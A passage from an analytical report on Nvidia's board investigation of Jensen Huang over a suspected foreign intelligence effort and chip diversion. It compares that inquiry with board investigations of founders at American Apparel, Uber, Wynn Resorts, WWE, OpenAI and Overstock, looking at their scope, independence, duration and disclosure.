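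Balfour's test is the right one, and Nvidia has not explained how the new post would meet it. The company didn't answer when Reuters asked why the three officers would report to Huang. Because Huang is under investigation, he should have no power over the pay or job of the person who enforces the rules he may have broken. The board could fix this by passing a short resolution reserving those decisions for the independent directors.

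Nvidia also announced on 30 November that AI cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. This requirement addresses diversion more directly than a new executive would. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, but Nvidia sells millions. Location checks can't reveal who is using a chip remotely, so Nvidia will also apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access.

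These measures may help Nvidia settle the derivative lawsuits, since shareholders often accept governance reforms as part of a deal. But the measures don't excuse earlier failures. Boeing's directors still had to settle even though the board created a safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes. Nvidia also hasn't asked the export control committee or the new officers to find out where Megaspeed's chips went, whether any secrets reached Alice Huang, or what the directors knew before October 2026.

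## How other boards investigated their founders

Other boards investigated the person who built their company before Nvidia's did. Five useful comparisons are Dov Charney at the clothing company American Apparel, Travis Kalanick at Uber, Steve Wynn at the casino operator Wynn Resorts, Vince McMahon at the wrestling company WWE, and Sam Altman at OpenAI. McMahon bought his business from his father in 1982, but he turned it from a regional promotion into an international one. A sixth case, Patrick Byrne at the online retailer Overstock, has the facts most similar to Nvidia's.

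Because these six cases were chosen, they show what can happen when a board investigates a founder, but not how often. They are well documented partly because they went badly, and a board that quietly clears its founder seldom leaves a public record. Four of the five cases in the table concerned sexual misconduct or harassment, and none was mainly about export controls or classified intelligence.

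| Case | What set it off | Who oversaw it | Who investigated | Interviews and documents | Chief executive meanwhile | What the company published | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Apparel, 2014 | An audit committee's concerns about Charney's conduct and spending | A "Suitability Committee" of directors | FTI Consulting | Not published | Suspended | The result, in brief | Board dismissed him |
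| Uber, 2017 | A former engineer's account of sexual harassment | A special committee of the board | Covington & Burling | More than 200 interviews, 3 million documents | In charge, then on leave when the results came out | Recommendations without findings | He resigned a week later |
| Wynn Resorts, 2018 | A newspaper report of alleged sexual misconduct | A committee of independent directors | Gibson Dunn | Not published | Resigned after 11 days | No report | He sold his shares, and regulators fined the company |
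| WWE, 2022–23 | Anonymous emails about a payment to a former employee | A special committee of the board | Simpson Thacher | Not published | Gave up most duties, then retired | The total of unrecorded payments | He returned by using his votes |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | The board's dismissal of Altman over candour | A special committee of new directors | WilmerHale | Dozens of interviews, more than 30,000 documents | In charge, but off the board | A summary of findings | Board endorsed him |
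| Nvidia, 2026 | Reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang | Independent directors, not named | Joon H. Kim and Wachtell | Not published | In charge, out for 11 days, then back | Short statements and a list of subjects | Unfinished |

### American Apparel suspended its founder first

American Apparel's board did the most to keep its founder, Dov Charney, away from the evidence. In the spring of 2014 the board's audit committee examined his conduct, and its findings led most directors to consider suspending him. They offered him a paid consultancy with no authority over staff or money. When the two sides could not agree, the board voted unanimously to suspend him.

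That account comes from David Danziger, one of the directors. Charney declared that the board had told him to resign or be fired and have the reasons leaked to the press. Judge Kumar (2017) set out both accounts for a California appeals court in *Charney v. Standard General, L.P.* The board's letter to Charney accused him of repeatedly breaking the harassment policy and using company assets for himself without approval. He denied wrongdoing.

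Charney had 27 per cent of the stock when he began to fight back, according to Apparel News' *2014 Newsmakers*. Standard General, a New York hedge fund, helped him buy more. In a July 2014 ownership filing, Charney reported a stake of 43 per cent, but he had to share control of those votes with the fund. The same week, the company, the fund and Charney agreed on terms for an investigation. Fortune (2014) reported that five of the seven directors would leave, and that Charney could play no part in the business or supervise anyone until a new committee had decided whether he was fit to return.

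The suspension led to a demand for repayment that the directors may not have expected. Lion Capital, which had lent the company about $10 million, declared that removing Charney had put the loan in default. It withdrew the demand a week later, according to American Apparel's *Form 10-K*, and Standard General's affiliate then took over the loan.

FTI Consulting, which employs forensic accountants and investigators, conducted the investigation under the new committee. Charney declared that Jones Day, the company's law firm, was really running it while also defending the company against him in an arbitration. If so, the board had created the kind of conflict that independent counsel is meant to prevent. Danziger also had a conflict, because he sat on the audit committee that first investigated Charney, voted to suspend him, and then joined the committee that decided whether Charney could come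 back.

In mid-December the committee unanimously found Charney unsuitable, and the board dismissed him for cause. The Los Angeles Times' *American Apparel fires CEO Dov Charney, hires replacement* (2014) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the second inquiry had turned up further alleged misconduct, including "financial improprieties". The same person said that Charney had been entitled to two meetings with the committee and attended one.

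Charney said the directors had offered a few days earlier to drop the investigation and pay him severance if he gave up his fight for control. Such an offer would be ordinary in a business dispute, but it would also mean the directors were willing to trade away the findings, which is awkward for a board that says it wants the truth.

American Apparel's investigation of Dov Charney cost $10.4 million in 2014, according to Retail Gazette's *American Apparel's Dov Charney under investigation*. The company had only $8.3 million in cash at the end of that year (American Apparel, 2015) and filed for bankruptcy the following October. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in $10.4 million of revenue roughly every 12 minutes, so a lack of money cannot explain an incomplete search.

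Charney later sued Standard General for describing the investigation as "independent". Kumar and his colleagues ruled against him, partly because they considered independence a matter of opinion, which can't support a defamation claim. They did not decide whether the investigation had been independent. The ruling doesn't govern what a company may tell investors, but it is a reason to ask who chose, paid and instructed the investigators instead of relying on the word "independent". Nvidia also used that word on 8 and 10 November.

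### Uber and the limits of a narrow question

Kalanick helped set up the investigation that ended his time at Uber. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote that a manager had propositioned her and that the human resources department had protected him because he performed well. The next day Kalanick told employees that Eric Holder, a former U.S. attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his law partner at Covington & Burling, would review the matter. He said one of Uber's directors, its head of human resources and an in-house lawyer would join them.

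Two early investors, Mitch and Freada Kapor, objected publicly that Uber had picked insiders. Two of them worked for Kalanick, and one ran the department that Fowler had criticised. The year before, Holder had also argued to officials on Uber's behalf against fingerprint checks for drivers. If Huang stayed out of the choice of counsel as promised, Nvidia handled this step better.

The inquiry was nonetheless tough on Kalanick. Covington's lawyers interviewed more than 200 people and searched over three million documents in less than four months. Their first recommendation was that the board reconsider Kalanick's responsibilities and give some to others. The board adopted every recommendation and published the list on 13 June. Kalanick began a leave of absence that day, citing his mother's recent death among his reasons. A week later, he resigned after five large investors demanded it.

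So lawyers whose independence was open to question still produced a result that hurt the chief executive. It helped that more than 200 people talked to them, and that Fowler had already published her account, so nobody at Uber could edit it. Kim has a similar public record in the congressional transcripts.

The scope of the lawyers' mandate mattered more than their old ties. Holder and Albarrán had been asked about Uber's workplace, and their June recommendations addressed it but gave no sign of a data breach the year before. In November 2017 Uber's new chief executive revealed that hackers had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers a year earlier, and that the company had paid them $100,000 and kept quiet. A different law firm had discovered this while examining Uber's security team for the board.

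Nvidia's list of subjects has a comparable gap, because Kim could answer every question on it without establishing where Megaspeed's chips went.

### Wynn Resorts and the regulators' power

On 26 January 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that dozens of people had described a pattern of sexual misconduct by Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts, towards his employees. He denied it and blamed his former wife, whom he was fighting in court. The company's board formed a committee of independent directors the same day and named its chair, Patricia Mulroy, a former member of Nevada's gaming commission. Nvidia still hasn't named anyone on its investigating committee.

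Wynn resigned on 6 February, after 11 days, and sold all his shares in March. He had owned about 12 per cent of the company, more than three times Huang's share of Nvidia. But a casino company needs a state licence to operate, and regulators can withdraw it if they consider the people in charge unsuitable. Wynn Resorts was then building a $2.6 billion casino near Boston. Its directors had to consider what officials in Nevada and Massachusetts would do if he stayed.

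Nvidia also depends on government licences, but that dependence helped to bring Huang back, whereas Wynn Resorts' dependence pushed Wynn out. The gaming regulators wanted to know whether Wynn Resorts deserved its licence and had no stake in the company's sales. The Trump administration takes a share of some of Nvidia's sales, so its support for Huang is weaker evidence about him.

Unlike the directors, the regulators also published their findings. Massachusetts investigators released a long report in 2019, after the settlement of a lawsuit Wynn had brought to keep out material he considered privileged. They found that several executives had known of allegations against Wynn and failed to investigate, and that some had helped to conceal them. Nevada fined the company $20 million. Massachusetts fined it $35 million and fined Matthew Maddox, Wynn's successor as chief executive, $500,000. Wynn,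 who has always denied the allegations, agreed in 2023 to pay Nevada $10 million and stay out of its casino industry.

The inquiry into Wynn eventually extended to the conduct of his successor, Maddox, who had worked under him for years. Nvidia's board took a similar risk when Colette Kress stood in for Huang, though nobody has accused her of concealing anything.

### WWE and the founder with the votes

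In the spring of 2022, WWE's directors received anonymous emails about a $3 million agreement between McMahon and a departing employee, and they hired Simpson Thacher to investigate. The inquiry was private until The Wall Street Journal reported it in June. McMahon then handed his duties as chief executive to his daughter Stephanie but kept charge of the wrestling storylines, so many possible witnesses still answered to him. He retired in July.

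The lawyers found more payments. By August, WWE had disclosed that McMahon had personally paid or agreed to pay $19.6 million over about 16 years. The company had not recorded these amounts, and it corrected its accounts.

The SEC's *Vince McMahon, Former CEO of WWE, Charged for Failure to Disclose* (2025) explains why McMahon's payments belonged in WWE's books even though he made them with his own money. He had signed two of the agreements, for $3 million and $7.5 million, on behalf of both himself and WWE, and in return the two women gave up possible claims against the company. He did not tell the board, the lawyers or the auditor, and the SEC found that WWE had therefore overstated its 2018 profit by about 8 per cent. McMahon paid a $400,000 penalty and returned about $1.3 million to the company, without admitting or denying the findings.

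The WWE case is a useful guide to Nvidia's notice of 4 December, in which Nvidia mentions unreported relationships while explaining its weak financial controls. A relationship can affect the accounts if the executive has made promises in the company's name, or if it is with a customer that received special terms. Nvidia has told the SEC that its weaknesses caused no errors in earlier statements. WWE's directors learned of errors in their company's earlier statements only after their lawyers had looked for unreported agreements, and Kim's team should look for such agreements too.

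In November 2022 WWE announced that the investigation was over and disbanded the committee. WWE's directors told McMahon in December that they opposed his return. But he held about 80 per cent of the votes, and in January he removed three directors and appointed himself and two former executives. Two more directors left, including Man Jit Singh, who had led the investigation. McMahon later repaid $17.4 million of the investigation's costs.

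The WWE committee seems to have done its main job well. It found the payments, corrected the accounts and saw the chief executive leave. But it could not make the result last, because he could still dismiss its members. No one at Nvidia has that power, and Huang's return required the directors' consent.

WWE's shares rose sharply when McMahon came back in January 2023 because investors expected him to sell the company, so the rise was not evidence about his conduct. He sold it within months, and WWE became part of a new group called TKO. According to KSTP's *Former WWE CEO Vince McMahon reaches deal with SEC*, he resigned from TKO in January 2024 after a former employee sued him and accused him of serious sexual misconduct, which he denies.

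### OpenAI took Altman back before its review

OpenAI's investigation is the closest match on timing. On 17 November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and on 21 November the company agreed to rehire him. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Their replacements hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, after Altman was back in charge.

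WilmerHale finished its investigation in three months, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and that its public explanation had been accurate. The board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or what OpenAI had told investors. WilmerHale criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

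That last phrase is weaker than it looks, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. A finding that Altman's conduct did not is compatible with many views of how he behaved. The question also suited the company, which had already rehired him. Nvidia's investigating committee should ask Kim what Huang did and what he told the directors, rather than whether his conduct requires dismissal, and should take responsibility for that decision itself.

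OpenAI handled two things better than Nvidia has so far. Altman stayed off the board until the review was over, so he had no vote on how the directors used it and could not claim access to their legal advice as a director. Nvidia made Huang a director again on the day he returned. OpenAI's committee also revisited Altman's rehiring once it had the findings, and recommended that the full board endorse it. That gave the directors a set time to confirm or reverse a decision they had made in a hurry. This step may have been a formality, since reversing the decision would have provoked another staff revolt. But Nvidia's directors have not promised to revisit Huang's return at all, though they still could.

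Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had taken no part in Altman's dismissal. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, which gave them a reason to hope the deal had been a good one. Nvidia's directors face this problem more directly, since they voted for Huang's return themselves.

WilmerHale also had an easier task than Kim. It had to explain a decision that a handful of directors had made a few weeks earlier, and nearly all the evidence was in OpenAI's files or the memories of people who agreed to talk. Kim cannot get much of the evidence he needs.

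### Overstock, the nearest match on the facts

On 12 August 2019 Patrick Byrne, who had run Overstock for 20 years, published a statement about his part in what he called "Deep State" investigations. He soon said he had had a relationship with Maria Butina, a Russian gun-rights activist. Butina had pleaded guilty the previous December to conspiring to act in the United States as an unregistered agent of Russia, and a judge had sentenced her to 18 months in prison. Byrne said he had reported his contacts with her to the FBI and that agents had encouraged him to continue the relationship.

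Overstock's shares lost about a third of their value in two days. On 22 August Byrne resigned, writing that his presence could complicate matters such as the company's insurance. He sold his shares the next month. Overstock does not appear to have announced an independent investigation of the relationship, so Nvidia's board has no method to copy from this case.

Overstock's directors may have seen little need for an investigation. The company sold furniture and household goods, and probably had few secrets that Russia would have wanted. Byrne had gone public himself, and he said the FBI already knew. Butina had also admitted in court to her link to a foreign government. No court has established such a link for Alice Huang.

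There was apparently no inquiry in the case where a court had confirmed the foreign link, but there have been several in the case where officials only suspect one. This makes sense because an investigation is most useful when the facts are in doubt and the company has something to lose, and both are true of Nvidia.

### Where Huang's leverage came from

Founders who return after a board has turned against them usually have some hold over the company. McMahon's was his shareholder votes. Charney had fewer votes and pledged them to a hedge fund that eventually supported his dismissal. Altman owned no significant stake in OpenAI, but his employees were ready to leave with him. Huang owned about 3.6 per cent of Nvidia, a valuable stake but too small to win a shareholder vote by itself.

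His support came from outside the company. In *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, Kahn (2026) lists the fall in Nvidia's shares, turmoil in the wider market, and pressure from shareholders and President Trump. Linda Ford, head of the Chartered Governance Institute in Britain and Ireland, added that the directors had no succession plan. She said the episode showed "how hard it is for a board to hold its position" when one person is the centre of the company's leadership.

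Nvidia's staff showed no public sign of a revolt like the one at OpenAI. Kress described their opinion as mixed, and the business carried on. This suggests that the directors were freer to wait for Kim than OpenAI's directors were to wait for WilmerHale. They were under pressure over the share price and politics, and a temporary chief executive with a strong forecast might have withstood the share-price pressure for a few more months.

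McMahon owed his return to nobody, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, argues that Huang came back owing his job partly to the president. If that is right, Nvidia's directors, unlike the five earlier boards, would have to consider how the officials who license the company's exports might react to an adverse finding by Kim.

Some governance experts see nothing wrong with how the board responded. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Kahn that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders and that the market's reaction suggested this board had served them well. He made the argument at greater length on 2 December in *Harvard Law professor* (Fried, 2026). Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, said that Huang's absence was doing the company more harm than his return would.

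Fried's view of the directors' duty is orthodox, and it fairly answers critics who write as though the board should have punished Huang for its own sake. But he judges the results by the share price, which can mislead. WWE's shares also jumped when McMahon returned, and he was gone again a year later. Two days after Fried's article, Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses and a late quarterly report. The disclosures don't prove Fried wrong, but they show that it was too early to speak of results.

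In *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, Tian (2026) and fellow critics Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques accept that some founders earn a second chance, as Steve Jobs did at Apple. But they argue that chief executives who leave over misconduct or dishonesty do not return, citing Hurd at Hewlett-Packard, Harry Stonecipher at Boeing and Easterbrook at McDonald's.

None of those three founded the company he ran. A board can replace one hired manager with another, and investors rarely believe that the business depends on him. The record is more mixed for people who built their companies. McMahon returned after allegations of misconduct. Altman returned within days of his board accusing him of a lack of candour, the same fault that Harvey Jones reportedly named to Nvidia's staff. Huang's return is therefore less of a break with precedent than Tian and his colleagues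 suggest, though the precedents may not be good ones.

### How long it took and what came out

The four inquiries with known dates took between three and seven months. OpenAI's was the shortest, Uber's took almost four months, American Apparel's about five from the July agreement, and WWE's about seven. If Kim works at a similar pace from 10 November, he will finish between February and June 2027. Nvidia's next annual meeting, when shareholders vote on the directors, falls around June. Requests from prosecutors could delay him further, and a board that wanted to hold the vote before he finished could easily find reasons for delay.

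None of the five companies published its investigators' full report. Uber released its lawyers' recommendations, including that Kalanick have less power, but not the findings behind them. WWE disclosed a figure because it had to correct its accounts. American Apparel announced that Charney was unfit to return but left anonymous sources to give the reasons. Standard General made a similar statement, and Kumar noted when he ruled on it that nobody could prove it false because it contained no specific findings about Charney.

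OpenAI gave the fullest account of its conclusions, in a few paragraphs. It wrote in its summary that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the lawyers submitted a report that the company did not publish. Both may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether a written report exists.

By these standards, it would be normal for Nvidia to publish a page and a half next spring, but brief summaries have served other boards poorly. OpenAI's summary did not end the argument about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that, more than two years later, The New Yorker described memos in which senior staff had collected what its writers called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the former directors had seen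 those documents. If WilmerHale weighed them and found them unpersuasive, a published explanation would have helped Altman when the allegations resurfaced.

By contrast, Kim's own reports on Andrew Cuomo and the FDIC were long and public, but his client in both cases was a public body. Judging by the five companies here, how much gets published seems to depend more on the client's habits than on the lawyer's.

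### What outsiders found afterwards

An investigation is easiest to judge when someone with stronger powers has investigated the same events. That happened to some degree in all five cases, with very different results.

WWE's directors did best. In 2025, the SEC issued findings on two agreements worth $10.5 million. The company had disclosed $19.6 million in payments two and a half years earlier, and the SEC found no payments that the board's lawyers had missed. The later lawsuit against McMahon contains much graver allegations than the company disclosed, but no court has ruled on them.

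The Wynn Resorts investigation looks the worst of these. Regulators published far more than the board had, including what other executives knew. But the directors' committee never released a report, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed those facts or found them and kept them private. Either would count against leaving such investigations to a board.

Uber's case falls somewhere in between. In 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had tolerated sexual harassment and retaliation, and the company paid $4.4 million to settle. This finding supported Fowler's account and what Covington's recommendations implied. The data theft that Uber had hidden was new information, but it was outside the scope of Covington's investigation.

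The SEC opened a formal inquiry in early 2015 into matters arising from the American Apparel committee's review. Charney's lawyers had called that review "a complete sham", according to FashionNetwork's *U.S. SEC probes American Apparel on matter related to ex-CEO*. No public charges appear to have followed, but the SEC can close a case for many reasons, so the lack of charges doesn't show that either side was right.

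OpenAI is still under scrutiny. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May asking for a briefing and documents on how the company handles conflicts of interest, including his investments in other businesses. The request is not a finding, but it concerns a subject that the 2024 summary barely covers beyond a line about strengthening the conflict-of-interest policy.

In each case where outsiders learned something new, they either had a power that the board's lawyers lacked or were pursuing a question that the lawyers had not been asked. Gaming regulators could threaten a licence, and Uber's second law firm was looking at a different department. Nvidia already faces outsiders of both kinds. The Justice Department can subpoena Megaspeed's banks, California is asking about leaked information, and Tian and his colleagues cite reports that the SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting.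 Kim's findings will be compared with those of outsiders sooner than any of the earlier investigators' findings were, perhaps before the directors have decided how much to release.
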